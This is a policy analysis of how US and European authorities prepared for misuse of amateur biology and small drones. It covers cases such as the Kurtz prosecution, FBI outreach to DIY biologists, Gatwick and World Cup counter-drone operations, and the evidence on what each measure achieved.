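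Kurtz's wife had died of heart failure, and the bacteria proved harmless. Prosecutors still charged him in June 2004 with two counts each of mail fraud and wire fraud, over $256 worth of bacteria that Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, had mailed to him. They said that Kurtz was not eligible to buy the bacteria as an individual, and that they were acting on public safety concerns, not his politics. Ferrell, who had cancer and suffered several strokes during the case, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in October 2007 and paid a $500 fine. On 21 April 2008 a federal judge dismissed the entire indictment against Kurtz. According to eipcp's *Artist cleared of all charges in precedent-setting case* (2008), the ruling meant that the alleged acts would not have been a crime even if Kurtz had done all of them. The Justice Department did not appeal.

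The first night's response is easy to defend, because a woman had died unexpectedly in a house with bacterial cultures and books on germ warfare, less than three years after mailed anthrax killed five people. The four years of prosecution that followed are much harder to defend, because investigators already knew there was no weapon.

### The FBI changes its approach

The FBI set up its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate in 2006, and at least one of the directorate's coordinators works in each of the bureau's 56 field offices. These agents are trained to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, and part of their job is to get to know local universities, companies and amateur laboratories before an incident occurs. Edward You, who led the outreach to biologists from headquarters, had worked in gene therapy and cancer research and joined the FBI after the attacks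 of September 2001.

The FBI had considerable distrust to overcome. *FBI, AAAS Collaborate on Ambitious Outreach to Biotech Researchers and DIY Biologists* (Lempinen, 2011) reports a poll in which only about a third of researchers were comfortable telling federal agents the details of their work, and 14 percent were comfortable with the FBI monitoring it. Lempinen wrote for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the FBI's partner in the outreach, so his account is a friendly one.

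The first meeting, in San Francisco in August 2009, brought FBI officials together with companies, academics and leading amateurs. Jason Bobe, who had co-founded a network called DIYbio, gave a talk. That November the FBI co-sponsored iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living cells, and agents gave a presentation there. The FBI held more meetings over the next two years, and in June 2012 it invited amateurs from the United States, Europe and Asia to a workshop in Walnut Creek, California.

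FBI agents wanted amateurs to act as a "neighborhood watch", report anything suspicious to the local coordinator, and tell them where the technology was going. According to Megan Palmer, a Stanford researcher quoted in Motherboard's *Why Is The FBI Reaching Out To Student Bioengineers?*, iGEM students also worked with the FBI to help biotech companies find weaknesses that might let a terrorist obtain materials. This small red-team test may be the most directly useful thing the partnership produced.

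The FBI also trained its own people. Colorado State University gave 11 agents and analysts a week-long course in synthetic biology, according to the university's *FBI gets synthetic biology crash course at CSU*.

### Why Americans mostly accepted it and many Europeans did not

The Kurtz case was one reason for American amateurs to cooperate with the FBI. Ellen Jorgensen, president of the New York community laboratory Genspace, had heard about the case and was wary when she first met FBI agents at iGEM in 2009. But she decided that a laboratory hoping to survive in New York after September 2001 "had better be proactive" about the bureau, and asked for an introduction to the local coordinator. When Genspace opened its laboratory in December 2010, a senior agent came to the reception.

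*Becoming biohackers* (Charisius, Friebe and Karberg, 2013) reports that the FBI also helped Genspace deal with the local fire safety and health authorities. Nathaniel Head, the agent who ran the 2012 workshop, told his guests that new regulations were the last thing the FBI wanted to see, according to a transcript on diyhpl.us. Amateurs who feared another raid or a licensing law therefore had good reason to talk to a friendly agent.

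Much of the FBI's outreach mattered less in Europe. German amateurs already worked under a strict law on genetic engineering, so the FBI's goodwill could not protect them. They also had no local coordinator. Edward You told CTC at West Point, a counterterrorism centre at the US Military Academy, in about 2017 that no foreign police force had an equivalent post. Rüdiger Trojok, one of Germany's most active amateurs, said that the scheme, which involved informing on friends, reminded him of the Stasi, the East German secret police, and that biohacking was "a civilian business". Charisius and his co-authors, German journalists who had spent two years doing amateur experiments, hesitated in the hotel lobby before going down to the FBI's workshop.

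One session there did little to calm such worries. Agents presented an invented character named Deb, who sneaked castor beans (the source of the poison ricin) into a community laboratory and argued angrily about politics. In the story, police later arrested her for experimenting with pathogens and toxins at home. The FBI wanted the audience to say they would report her. Someone asked whether the bureau had ever investigated, arrested or even heard of a real person like Deb, and Head said no.

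In *DIYbio and the "New FBI"*, Scroggins wrote that agents at the workshop often insisted they belonged to a "new FBI" that wanted to know people instead of arresting them. He also pointed out that the new FBI gathers and classifies information about possible threats. Both descriptions were true, and Europeans and Americans seem to have differed mainly over which mattered more.

Canada's experience suggests that outreach need not involve police. The country's public health agency held summits for amateur biologists in 2016 and 2020. The Canadians Eireiner interviewed praised the agency and had better relations with regulators than her interviewees in the other two countries she studied. She interviewed only eight people in Canada, most of them well connected, so amateurs who work alone may feel differently.

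People working alone are also the ones American outreach was least likely to reach. In 2026 police and hazardous-materials crews went twice to the homes of an 18-year-old in Irvine, California, who was doing his own cancer research. *Law Enforcement Investigate Teen's Experiments in Irvine Again* (2026) reports that the first investigation, in February, involved the family's landlord, and that FBI agents joined the second response in July. Silva (2026), in *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid*, reports that the family's lawyer called it a misunderstanding over legal chemicals. The case raised much the same kind of alarm as the one in Buffalo in 2004.

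### Rules on kits in Germany and the United States

The rules on kits had little to do with the fear of a home-made weapon. German law allows genetic engineering only in approved facilities, and in early 2017 the federal consumer protection office reminded the public that using a kit containing modified organisms at home could bring a fine of up to €50,000. That March it warned people about The Odin's bacterial kit, which should have contained only a harmless strain of *E. coli*. A Bavarian state laboratory had found bacteria in it that can cause disease, some of them resistant to several antibiotics. The EU's disease control agency judged the risk to users to be low, but the contamination was still a real hazard, and it came from poor manufacturing, which few people had been worrying about.

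In October 2017 Josiah Zayner, the founder of The Odin, streamed a video of himself injecting CRISPR material into his arm to make the muscle grow. It didn't work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded the next month that selling gene therapies for people to use on themselves, or kits for making them, was illegal without its approval.

The FDA had limited means of enforcement. Mehlman and colleagues explain that the agency has no authority over a treatment whose ingredients never cross state lines, or over instructions that aren't tied to a product. Inspectors might need a warrant to enter someone's home, and the agency could not afford to police thousands of tiny operations. By early 2023 it had taken no enforcement action against any amateur.

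California's legislature unanimously passed a law in 2019, also in response to Zayner. It requires anyone selling a "gene therapy kit" to put a warning on the package that the kit is not for self-administration. An *MIT Technology Review* article cited by Mehlman and colleagues found no product on sale that fitted the law's definition. The state's consumer affairs department also investigated Zayner that year on suspicion of practising medicine without a licence, but brought no charges.

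The label requirement may discourage a future seller, but it applied to nothing when it took effect. The FDA's statement was more useful because it clarified what sellers could and couldn't do. Neither would have much effect on someone who wanted to hurt other people.

### Notification in Britain

Britain has no specific rule for home gene-editing kits. Under regulations from 2014, anyone who wants to genetically modify an organism must first assess the risks and notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, of the premises they will use. In 2022, only two community laboratories, in London and Cambridge, had a notification in place.

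Several others had closed or gone quiet. One organiser told Eireiner that the "height of the community biology craze" was around 2016 and 2017. The decline doesn't fit well with the timing of the 2014 regulations, which came two years before the peak. The organisers complained of rising rents, too little money, exhausted volunteers and the loss of members during the Covid-19 pandemic, and did not blame the regulations. One said that nothing in British policy had been a barrier and that HSE's guidance was far more detailed than anything in the United States. Most of the British amateurs had never heard from a regulator.

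Eireiner interviewed only seven people in Britain, and she could not interview anyone the rules may have deterred from starting a laboratory. Still, the available evidence suggests that amateur biology can continue under a notification rule. Such a rule also gives the regulator a list of the laboratories that comply, whereas the FBI had to build its list through personal contacts.

### How much does hands-on skill limit amateurs?

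Police and regulators acted on the assumption that amateurs could do something dangerous or soon would be able to. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, argued that policymakers had exaggerated this danger. They pointed to tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice or by working beside an expert and can't fully write down. Published DNA sequences and cheap supplies do not provide it.

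Jefferson and her co-authors drew partly on evidence from researchers who had watched iGEM teams at work. The students on these teams had professors to guide them but still went through many rounds of failed experiments. One student who had planned to do some laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't time to learn the basics and then use them. Standard biological parts that worked in one laboratory often failed in another. Scientists at a workshop Jefferson's group held made a comparison with aircraft: engineers build them from well-understood parts, but that doesn't enable the general public to build an airliner. Jefferson's group objected to treating a possible future as if it had arrived, but did not claim that there was no threat.

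Eireiner's interviews from 2020 to 2022 fit this account. A British organiser told her that people learn laboratory work through something like an apprenticeship, and that community laboratories could not find enough trained volunteers to provide one.

The usual reply is that the barrier is real but falling. Community laboratories put beginners next to trained biologists, who can pass on tacit knowledge. Kits and online courses teach the simpler steps. AI can answer questions that once required a colleague, although it gave only limited help in the trial of 153 novices. *A Systematic Review of the Criminogenic Potential of Synthetic Biology*, published in 2020, also cites a concern that the poorly supervised market around self-experimentation could make some hard-to-get materials easier to find.

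The reply is persuasive about the direction of change but offers little evidence about its speed. The trouble undergraduates had with a summer project in 2009 doesn't show what a determined person could do in 2026, and neither does a list of courses. The skill argument is a good reason not to worry much about a beginner with a $209 kit, but it doesn't apply to professionals. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters of 2001, Bruce Ivins, was an army laboratory scientist with a top secret clearance. Most amateurs in the 2021 survey also had scientific training, so being an amateur doesn't reliably mean lacking the skill.

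### The laboratories at Reedley and Las Vegas

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small Californian town of Reedley, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a hole in the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that she found laboratory equipment, medical freezers, about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some with labels such as "Ebola" and "HIV".

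Local officials had difficulty getting federal help. The FBI closed its inquiry because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property, according to a summary of the committee's report by the conservative blog Legal Insurrection (2023). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, refused to take a call from local officials, also according to the report. Harper said the CDC also turned down a request to identify the unlabelled samples. The CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism, Newsweek reported. Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, thanked the local congressman, Jim Costa, for helping to bring in the federal agencies, according to the local public radio station KVPR (2023).

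The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, ran a business selling Covid-19 tests, and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud over those tests. He has since been convicted, but ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reported in August that the court had postponed his sentencing so that he could ask for a new trial. The sentencing was delayed again in October. State health officials were still removing the last materials from the warehouse on 9 November 2026, almost four years after Harper saw the hose, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

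Early in 2026, police and FBI agents searched a house in Las Vegas and found what they suspected was another unlicensed laboratory. Investigators linked the house to Zhu, so the case is better evidence about his businesses than about hobbyists, though some biosecurity writers have taken it as proof that people can now set up serious laboratories at home.

Neither discovery is known to have started with a tip from an amateur biologist, which is unsurprising. Amateurs can report only people they come across, and Zhu was a businessman with no need of a community laboratory. The FBI's role is more awkward, because its coordinators' job includes working with local officials who find something like this. The bureau apparently looked for a weapon, found none and left the town to deal with the vials. Its programme focused on terrorism and did not cover negligent or fraudulent laboratories. An ordinary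 building inspection worked better, though Reedley was lucky to have an attentive inspector.

### The four tests

So far, no attack is known to have come from a gene-editing kit or a community laboratory. Edward You said in about 2017 that the FBI's contacts with amateur laboratories had produced "no identified threats". Officials had not prepared for any of the harms that did occur, which were contaminated kits, people injecting themselves, and a test business with unsafe freezers.

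The outreach prepared organised amateurs to the extent that they knew whom to call by about 2010. It has never been tested by a real emergency, which Palmer called a "triggering event", and the Reedley case suggests it might not do well in one. The kit rules left regulators less prepared. Germany could enforce its law, but the FDA lacked the reach to police homes, and California's labelling rule had no product to apply to.

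Outreach changed relations between the FBI and amateurs. The Boston coordinator became a regular at DIYbio meetings, and an FBI spokeswoman told Charisius and colleagues that no laboratory had ever had to close. Scientists warned the bureau about the misuse of gene editing, which helped it plan. There is no way to show whether any of this prevented an attack. Britain and Germany had nothing like the FBI's programme and also have no known attack by an amateur, so the absence of attacks in the United States is weak evidence that the programme worked. The people who came to the meetings were also the least likely to be planning an attack.

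The programme was probably cheap, since it took mostly agents' time and a few conferences, and much of that was useful for other work. Coordinators also handle other kinds of scares. An FBI official at Walnut Creek described a call that week about white powder on a green at the US Open golf tournament, which turned out to be someone's ashes. Edward You went on loan to the health department in 2019 and spent two years helping to protect the development and delivery of Covid-19 vaccines. The worst recorded harm was to Kurtz and Ferrell, before the outreach began.

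## Drones, from hobbyist registration to police powers to bring them down, 2012 to 2026

Small drones reached far more people than gene-editing kits did, so officials had to plan for careless owners as well as criminals. They worried about collisions with aircraft, spying and attacks. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2012), testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers all three. GAO said that unmanned aircraft could not see and avoid other aircraft as a pilot can, and that no federal agency had specific responsibility for the privacy questions they raised. It also noted that in September 2011 the FBI had reported a plot to fly a model aircraft packed with plastic explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. In 2008 GAO had advised the Transportation Security Administration to examine the security risks of civilian drones, but four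 years later the agency had not acted on this advice.

### Registration, 2012 to 2018

In February 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fit civilian drones into American airspace. The same act barred the agency from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", meaning an unmanned aircraft flown for fun and kept in sight. The ban covered members of model aircraft clubs, who had followed voluntary guidelines since 1981, and most people who would soon buy camera drones.

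By late 2015 the FAA expected Americans to buy 1.6 million hobby drones that year, about half of them in the last three months. It had received 238 reports of potentially unsafe flights in 2014, and the rate had more than doubled since February 2015. Pilots reported drones near major airports, and firefighters reported them over wildfires. The agency published its *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) on 16 December and put it into force five days later, without the usual prior public comment period. Owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds had to give their name and address, pay $5 and mark each aircraft with a number. Anyone who failed to register risked up to three years in prison.

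The FAA put the cost at $56 million through 2020 and claimed a net benefit of $327 million, because the old paper system for commercial drones would have cost $383 million. The calculation included no estimate of accidents prevented.

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist near Washington, challenged the registration rule without a lawyer and won. In *Taylor v. Huerta*, decided on 19 May 2017, the D.C. Circuit held that requiring hobbyists to register violated Congress's ban on model aircraft rules. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote, "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler." The court accepted that registration might improve safety, but said only Congress could lift the ban. Congress restored registration that December in its annual defence act, as the court noted in *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), a second case that Taylor lost. In October 2018 Congress repealed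 the ban.

A more basic limit of the registration system was that it relied on drone owners to comply. Angela Stubblefield, an FAA security official, told senators in June 2018 that the agency had made it "for the compliant, those who want to follow the rules" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *S. 2836, The Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018*, 2019). The FAA had considered making shops register drones at the till, but decided against it because many buyers were buying gifts, others would order from abroad, and shops feared long queues.

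Senator Ron Johnson, the committee's chairman, compared the 1 million registrations with an estimate of 4 million drones and saw the difference of 3 million as a security gap. The gap was smaller, because the 4 million was a forecast for 2021 and a hobbyist's single registration covered every drone he owned. But Johnson was right that a buyer with bad intentions could choose not to register. Even when a drone was registered, its registration number was of little use to a police officer watching it from 300 feet below.

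### How Remote ID works, and why it took until 2024

Remote ID, a signal that a drone broadcasts in flight over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, was meant to solve that last problem. It gives the drone's identity and position, along with the location of the operator or the takeoff point. The FAA calls it a "digital license plate". GAO's *Drones* (2024) describes three ways to comply. Owners can fly a drone with a built-in transmitter, attach a separate module to an older drone, or fly without either in a small number of approved areas. A built-in transmitter gives the operator's position during the flight, but a module gives only the takeoff point, and the operator may have left by the time an officer gets there.

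The signal doesn't contain the owner's name. An officer has to pick up the signal on a nearby phone or sensor, read the drone's number, and look it up in the FAA's registration database, which is closed to the public.

An advisory committee gave the FAA its recommendations for Remote ID in September 2017. The ban on model aircraft rules was still in force, and Stubblefield told senators that the ban made new rules nearly impossible. In December 2019 the agency published a proposal that would have required drones to report over the internet as well as by broadcast. It dropped the internet requirement from the final rule in January 2021, admitting that it had not foreseen many of the difficulties. Manufacturers had to comply by September 2022 and operators by September 2023. Days before the operators' deadline, the FAA said that many owners might find it "difficult or impossible" to comply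 in time, and it held off enforcement until 16 March 2024.

Even then, police could make little use of Remote ID. GAO found that the state, local and tribal agencies it contacted knew little about the system and had received no guidance from the FAA on how to use it. To learn who owned a drone, they had to ask one of 25 FAA agents nationwide, who also worked on drug smuggling and typically took up to 48 hours to answer, while a typical hobby drone can fly for about half an hour. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said this process would seriously delay an investigation. One large city force had expected direct access to the database and found it had none. The agencies GAO contacted were not a representative sample.

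The FAA has since built a tool that police can use to look up whose drone is overhead, about ten years after the first registration rule. The agency showed police how to use an application for the tool at a conference in March 2026. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has agreed to connect to it. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and had no direct access, according to GAO's update on its recommendations. The update also lists a DHS plan for its own police app as unfinished, though its latest information on the plan is from March 2025.

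### Why stopping a drone was illegal for most police

Police need legal authority to stop a drone, even when they know it is dangerous. The Department of Justice (2020) explained why in an advisory with the FAA and two other agencies. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so statutes written to protect airliners also protect a $500 quadcopter. Other laws protect the radio signals that control it.

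| What police might do | Laws they could break |
|---|---|
| Read the signals between drone and controller | Wiretap Act, and a law on recording who is communicating with whom |
| Jam the control signal or GPS | Radio laws against jamming, and a law against satellite interference |
| Take over the controls | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Aircraft Piracy Act |
| Shoot it down or catch it in a net | Aircraft Sabotage Act |

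Radar, cameras and microphones carry less legal risk because they don't read anyone's communications. But a radar can't read a serial number or find the operator. Police can get a court order to record signalling data, but only for an ongoing investigation, which doesn't help an officer watching for drones over a parade. The advisory also warned buyers that the FAA had seen detection products perform very differently from their makers' claims.

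In December 2016, Congress gave the Defense and Energy departments power to stop drones over their own sites. At the June 2018 hearing, Johnson said he had been "shocked" to learn that the Secret Service had no such power when protecting the president. He showed a video of an Islamic State drone dropping a grenade in Iraq. Scott Brunner of the FBI said many counter-drone products were on the market, but the bureau could not legally use any of them in the United States.

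The law that followed in October 2018, the Preventing Emerging Threats Act, gave only DHS and the Justice Department legal authority to track, jam, seize or destroy drones in flight. The witnesses gave several reasons for starting with a narrow law. Jamming could interfere with passenger aircraft, so the FAA had to be involved at each site. DHS had not yet worked out procedures or tested equipment, and it did not want responsibility for protecting every event in the country. Johnson wanted a broader bill but cut it back, partly because he expected opposition.

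Congress also narrowed the legal exemption. The bill's opening line would have set aside the whole federal criminal code, which DHS lawyers wanted so that officers would not have to wonder which section applied. The enacted text, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* (2020), sets aside specific laws, including those on aircraft sabotage, wiretapping and computer fraud. It allows only actions "necessary to mitigate a credible threat" to a site or event the departments have designated.

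Senator Maggie Hassan, a former governor, identified the main weakness: state and local police would usually reach a drone first, but they lacked the federal agencies' powers. She asked whether those agencies could lend police their powers in an emergency, and the DHS lawyer replied that the authority was for the federal government. David Glawe, the department's intelligence chief, described a road race in Iowa where 25,000 people stood between two rows of buildings. He counted six drones overhead and hoped they were "friendlies". The race's security rating was too low for federal support.

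The act did direct DHS to evaluate the existing powers of state and local police, according to a factsheet from CISA (2022), the department's infrastructure security agency. But Congress took seven years to extend the federal counter-drone powers to them, and in the meantime renewed the federal powers for short periods. In March 2024 GAO reported that local police were still expected to arrive first under airport response plans, and it advised Congress to consider changing the law on counter-drone technology at airports.

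### Gatwick, December 2018

At about 9 p.m. on 19 December 2018, a security officer at London's Gatwick airport reported two drones near the perimeter. Controllers closed the runway, reopened it at 3 a.m., and closed it again 45 minutes later, when someone reported another drone. New sightings kept it shut throughout the next day, while police searched the area and the army brought in detection equipment. Flights resumed on the morning of 21 December but stopped again briefly that evening. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting some 140,000 passengers.

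Late on 21 December, Sussex Police arrested a couple from nearby Crawley. The man flew model aircraft, but his employer said he had been at work during the sightings. Police released the two without charge after about 36 hours, by which time newspapers had printed their names and photographs. The force closed its investigation in September 2019, after spending about £790,000 without finding a suspect, and paid the couple £200,000 in 2020.

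On 23 December a senior detective said it was possible that there had never been a drone, but the government and the force soon contradicted him. Police later counted 129 sightings, 109 of them from witnesses they considered credible, such as airport staff and police officers. No verified photograph has emerged. The chief constable acknowledged that police had launched their own drones to search, and that some witnesses may have seen those.

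The 109 credible sightings are weaker evidence than they sound. After the first report, everyone at the airport knew a drone had been reported, so later witnesses were not independent of earlier ones. People are also bad at judging the size and distance of a small light at night. The first officer may still have been right. Police remained convinced that at least two drones had flown, and an operator who landed and drove away would have left the same lack of evidence.

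In either case, the airport had no reliable equipment to confirm a sighting or rule one out. Closing a runway unnecessarily costs millions of pounds, but a collision could kill hundreds of people, so it was reasonable to close it after the first report. Because the airport could not rule out later reports either, it had to stay closed for as long as people kept reporting drones.

Britain had banned drones within a kilometre of an airport five months before Gatwick closed in December 2018, but the ban made no difference because nobody could find the operator. The government extended the zone to roughly five kilometres in March 2019, introduced registration that November, and in 2021 gave police the power to order a drone to land. Gatwick itself spent several million pounds on equipment to detect and stop drones, which probably mattered more.

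### New Jersey, late 2024

On 18 November 2024 people began reporting strange drones at night over northern New Jersey, some of them near Picatinny Arsenal, an army research site. Reports spread to neighbouring states, and politicians demanded that someone shoot the drones down. By mid-December the FBI had received more than 5,000 tips, which produced about 100 leads. Federal agencies sent cameras, drone-detection equipment and trained observers. They concluded in a joint statement that people had seen lawful drones, planes, helicopters and stars, none of which posed a danger. The FAA nevertheless banned drones over parts of the state for a month. In January 2025 the new White House said the FAA had authorised the flights for research and other purposes.

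Investigators could learn little from the number of reports. If one in 2,000 of New Jersey's more than 9 million people mistook a plane or a planet for a drone and called the FBI, the bureau would receive over 4,500 tips even if no unusual drones were flying. After the first week of news coverage, many more people than usual were watching the sky.

Remote ID, which was supposed to settle this sort of question, had been in force for eight months. It did settle some sightings, since a lawful drone broadcasts its identity to anyone with a receiver. But if an officer picks up no signal, the object may be a plane, a star, or a drone whose owner is breaking the rule. An ordinary flight-tracking app can rule out most planes, because they broadcast their position. Telling a star from an illegal drone then takes radar or a good camera, and few local forces had either.

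The false alarm also put aircraft at risk. People pointed lasers at what they thought were drones, and the FBI had to warn them that they were dazzling airline pilots. An untrained officer with permission to shoot could have done far more harm. The sightings made wider police powers politically popular, but they were better evidence that police needed detection equipment than that they needed weapons.

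### European airports, autumn 2025

Seven years after Gatwick, drone reports were still closing airports. On 22 September 2025 reported drones closed Copenhagen airport for almost four hours and Oslo airport for about three. Reports followed that week at several smaller Danish airports and military sites. Denmark's prime minister called the Copenhagen incident the most serious attack on Danish critical infrastructure to date and would not rule out Russian involvement. Munich airport closed on two successive nights in early October, disrupting thousands of passengers, and Brussels airport closed in November.

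The closures were much shorter than at Gatwick, but the operators were no easier to find. Danish police had not publicly identified anyone by the end of the year. A hostile state could have been responsible for some of the flights, as officials suspected, and the war in Ukraine had made that much more plausible than in 2018. Some of the sightings could also have been mistaken reports from nervous observers, as in New Jersey.

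Governments reacted quickly. Denmark banned all civilian drone flights during the week it hosted European leaders, and allied countries sent detection equipment and troops. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in October to let federal police shoot drones down, and in December Germany opened a joint drone defence centre for its federal and state police. The European Commission proposed a continent-wide network of sensors and interceptors. All of these measures came after the closures, although police and armies had been discussing most of them since Gatwick.

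### The American law of December 2025

President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act on 18 December 2025 as part of that year's defence act. State, local and tribal police and prison officers can now gain the power to detect, track, seize, disable or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat, according to *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*, a summary by the law firm Woods Rogers. *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, explains that officers must first complete federal training and may use only equipment that federal agencies have approved.

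The FBI opened a national counter-drone training centre in Huntsville, Alabama, in 2025. The Federal Emergency Management Agency has $500 million to distribute for counter-drone work in 2026 and 2027, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense*. The agency aimed the first half mainly at states hosting the 2026 football World Cup.

DHS and the Justice Department had 180 days to write the regulations, according to *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*, published by AAAE, an airport managers' association. That made them due on 16 June 2026, five days after the World Cup began. The departments issued an interim rule on 1 July, when the tournament was more than half over. The next day the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, took its own steps to put counter-drone technology, in its words, "in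 the hands of trained local law enforcement officials".

Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that CTIA, the mobile phone industry's trade association, asked the commission's staff to reconsider, arguing that they had departed from the commission's own interpretation of jamming. The dispute matters because many drones use the same frequencies as home Wi-Fi, so a careless attempt to disconnect one could also cut off people nearby.

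### Drones at the 2026 World Cup

The World Cup was the first large test of the federal preparations. The government declared no-drone zones around stadiums and fan areas, and a White House official said counter-drone technology covered all 78 matches in the United States, according to ABC News' *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology* (2026). Police had long seen a drone above a stadium as a potential weapon of mass destruction, according to ABC News' *At World Cup stadiums, there will be zero tolerance for drones* (2026).

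Federal agencies seized more than 300 drones in the first two weeks of the World Cup (ABC7 New York, *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup*, 2026). By the end of the tournament, the FBI had detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the zones and seized more than 700 (Putman, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, 2026). Authorities in Los Angeles seized 59 drones over 39 days (ABC7 Los Angeles, *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup*, 2026).

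These results are much better than anything police achieved at Gatwick. Agents detected drones and seized hundreds of them without a reported disaster. But more than half of the detected drones were not seized, and the totals include anyone who flew in a restricted area, whatever their purpose. The totals show that many people ignored the rules or didn't know about them, but not how many attacks the operation prevented, if any.

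A stronger candidate for a foiled attack came in June, when the FBI disrupted an alleged plot to use drones against a mixed martial arts event, UFC 250. The 2011 plot against the Pentagon also failed before anyone launched an aircraft, because the man behind it was getting his explosives from undercover FBI agents. Ordinary investigation stopped that plot, without counter-drone equipment.

### Feared harm and recorded harm

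Collisions have been rare. In September 2017 a hobby drone struck an army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, and in January 2025 another punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. Both aircraft landed safely, and neither drone operator meant to hit anything. Investigators identified the operator in the 2017 collision from a drone part lodged in the helicopter, with the manufacturer's help. That collision happened while the court's ruling had suspended registration for hobbyists.

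Reports of near misses are far more common, though many are unconfirmed. The FAA says it receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, or over 1,200 a year, compared with 238 reports of all kinds in 2014. Ownership has grown faster. The FAA estimated that people flew 200,000 hobby drones in 2014, and it counted about 2.4 million hobby and commercial drones by the end of 2022. Reports therefore fell from about 1.2 per thousand drones to about 0.5. The two rates don't cover exactly the same things, but there is no sign in them that the typical owner is becoming more dangerous.

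Nobody keeps an official count of spying by drone, but there are some serious cases. In January 2024 a Chinese graduate student photographed navy ships under construction in Virginia. Investigators caught him because his drone got stuck in a tree and a resident called the police. A month earlier, unidentified drones had flown over Langley Air Force Base, also in Virginia, for more than two weeks. The Defense Department already had counter-drone powers, but it neither brought the drones down nor publicly identified the operators, so legal authority alone was evidently not enough.

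Drone attacks are routine in war, and in August 2018 explosives carried by drones went off near Venezuela's president during a military parade in Caracas. In the United States, no drone attack is known to have killed anyone. FBI officials told senators in 2018 that such an attack could be imminent.

The harm from drones has come mainly through smuggling, especially into prisons. The US federal prison system recorded 23 drone incidents in 2018, 57 in 2019 and 479 in 2024. Prisons in England and Wales recorded 1,712 in the year to March 2025, 43 percent more than the year before. A drone can deliver drugs, phones or a knife to a particular cell window, which makes the prison wall much less useful. Some of the increase reflects better reporting, because the US system began counting only in 2018, and some incidents may be unconfirmed sightings. Even so, staff recover drones and packages often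 enough to show that the smuggling is real.

Brunner mentioned prison deliveries only briefly at the 2018 hearing, after a much longer passage on terrorism. The act covered federal prisons, but state prisons, which hold most American prisoners, were not covered until the 2025 law. Britain banned drones within 400 metres of closed prisons in January 2024, but incidents kept rising. The ban made it easier for police to charge people they caught but did little to help them catch anyone.

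### The civil liberties objection

The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the 2018 bill, arguing that the Defense Department already had counter-drone powers, so it was unclear why DHS and the Justice Department needed them too. Hayley Chang, the DHS lawyer, replied that the military's powers covered only certain military sites, so nobody could use them to protect the president or a crowd. She also said that the bill's "necessary" standard was stricter than the one that usually governs federal officers' use of force, and that the powers would end when the threat did.

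Chang made the stronger argument about need, but the worry about scope is harder to answer. Police may intercept signals without a warrant to track a drone, and seizing it means taking someone's property and often their footage. The 2018 act lets the departments that use the powers define a "credible threat". *Federal Government Advises on Federal Laws Potentially Violated When Intercepting Drones* (2020), from the privacy group EPIC, described the authority as broad. Congress did add limits, including a general rule that the departments delete intercepted communications within 180 days.

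Police have misused airspace rules before. During the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, the FAA restricted flights at the request of local police, who wanted to keep news helicopters away, according to recordings the Associated Press later obtained. A force with counter-drone equipment could similarly stop a journalist's drone and say afterwards that it had looked like a threat.

The 2025 law increases that risk, because the United States has about 18,000 police agencies and federal officials can't supervise them as closely as they supervise the FBI. The training and equipment rules partly address this, but they should do more to prevent incompetence than abuse. Supporters can fairly reply that local officers are the people who face the drone, and that Hassan's question about who would act in an emergency had gone unanswered for seven years. A sensible compromise would be to give police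 wide access to detection tools that don't read communications and require a published report each time an agency takes down a drone.

### The four tests

The forecasters often predicted correctly how people would misuse drones, naming smuggling, surveillance and flights near airports years before these became common. At least so far, they have been wrong about the relative frequency of different misuses, because they put terrorist attacks first and prison deliveries near the end of the list. They also paid little attention to false alarms, one of which closed Gatwick for longer than any confirmed drone has closed an airport.

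Regulators and police mostly prepared late. The FAA introduced drone registration in time for Christmas 2015, but it lapsed for hobbyists for seven months in 2017 because a clear statute had barred the FAA from requiring it. Remote ID became enforceable in 2024, before most police could use it. Local police gained counter-drone powers in December 2025 but had no working rule for using them until July 2026. Federal teams were ready for the World Cup, which had a fixed date, known venues and a budget. Prison governors dealing with drones on ordinary nights had none of these.

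The best evidence that preparation changed anything comes from the World Cup, where agents removed more than 700 drones from restricted airspace, but there is no comparison group and no way to know what those drones would have done. Drone incidents at prisons rose under registration, Remote ID and no-fly zones, which suggests that these rules did little to stop people who made money from breaking them. The evidence that rules influenced careless owners is slightly better, because reports per drone seem to have fallen. However, more experienced owners and built-in software that keeps many drones away from airports could explain that drop on their own.

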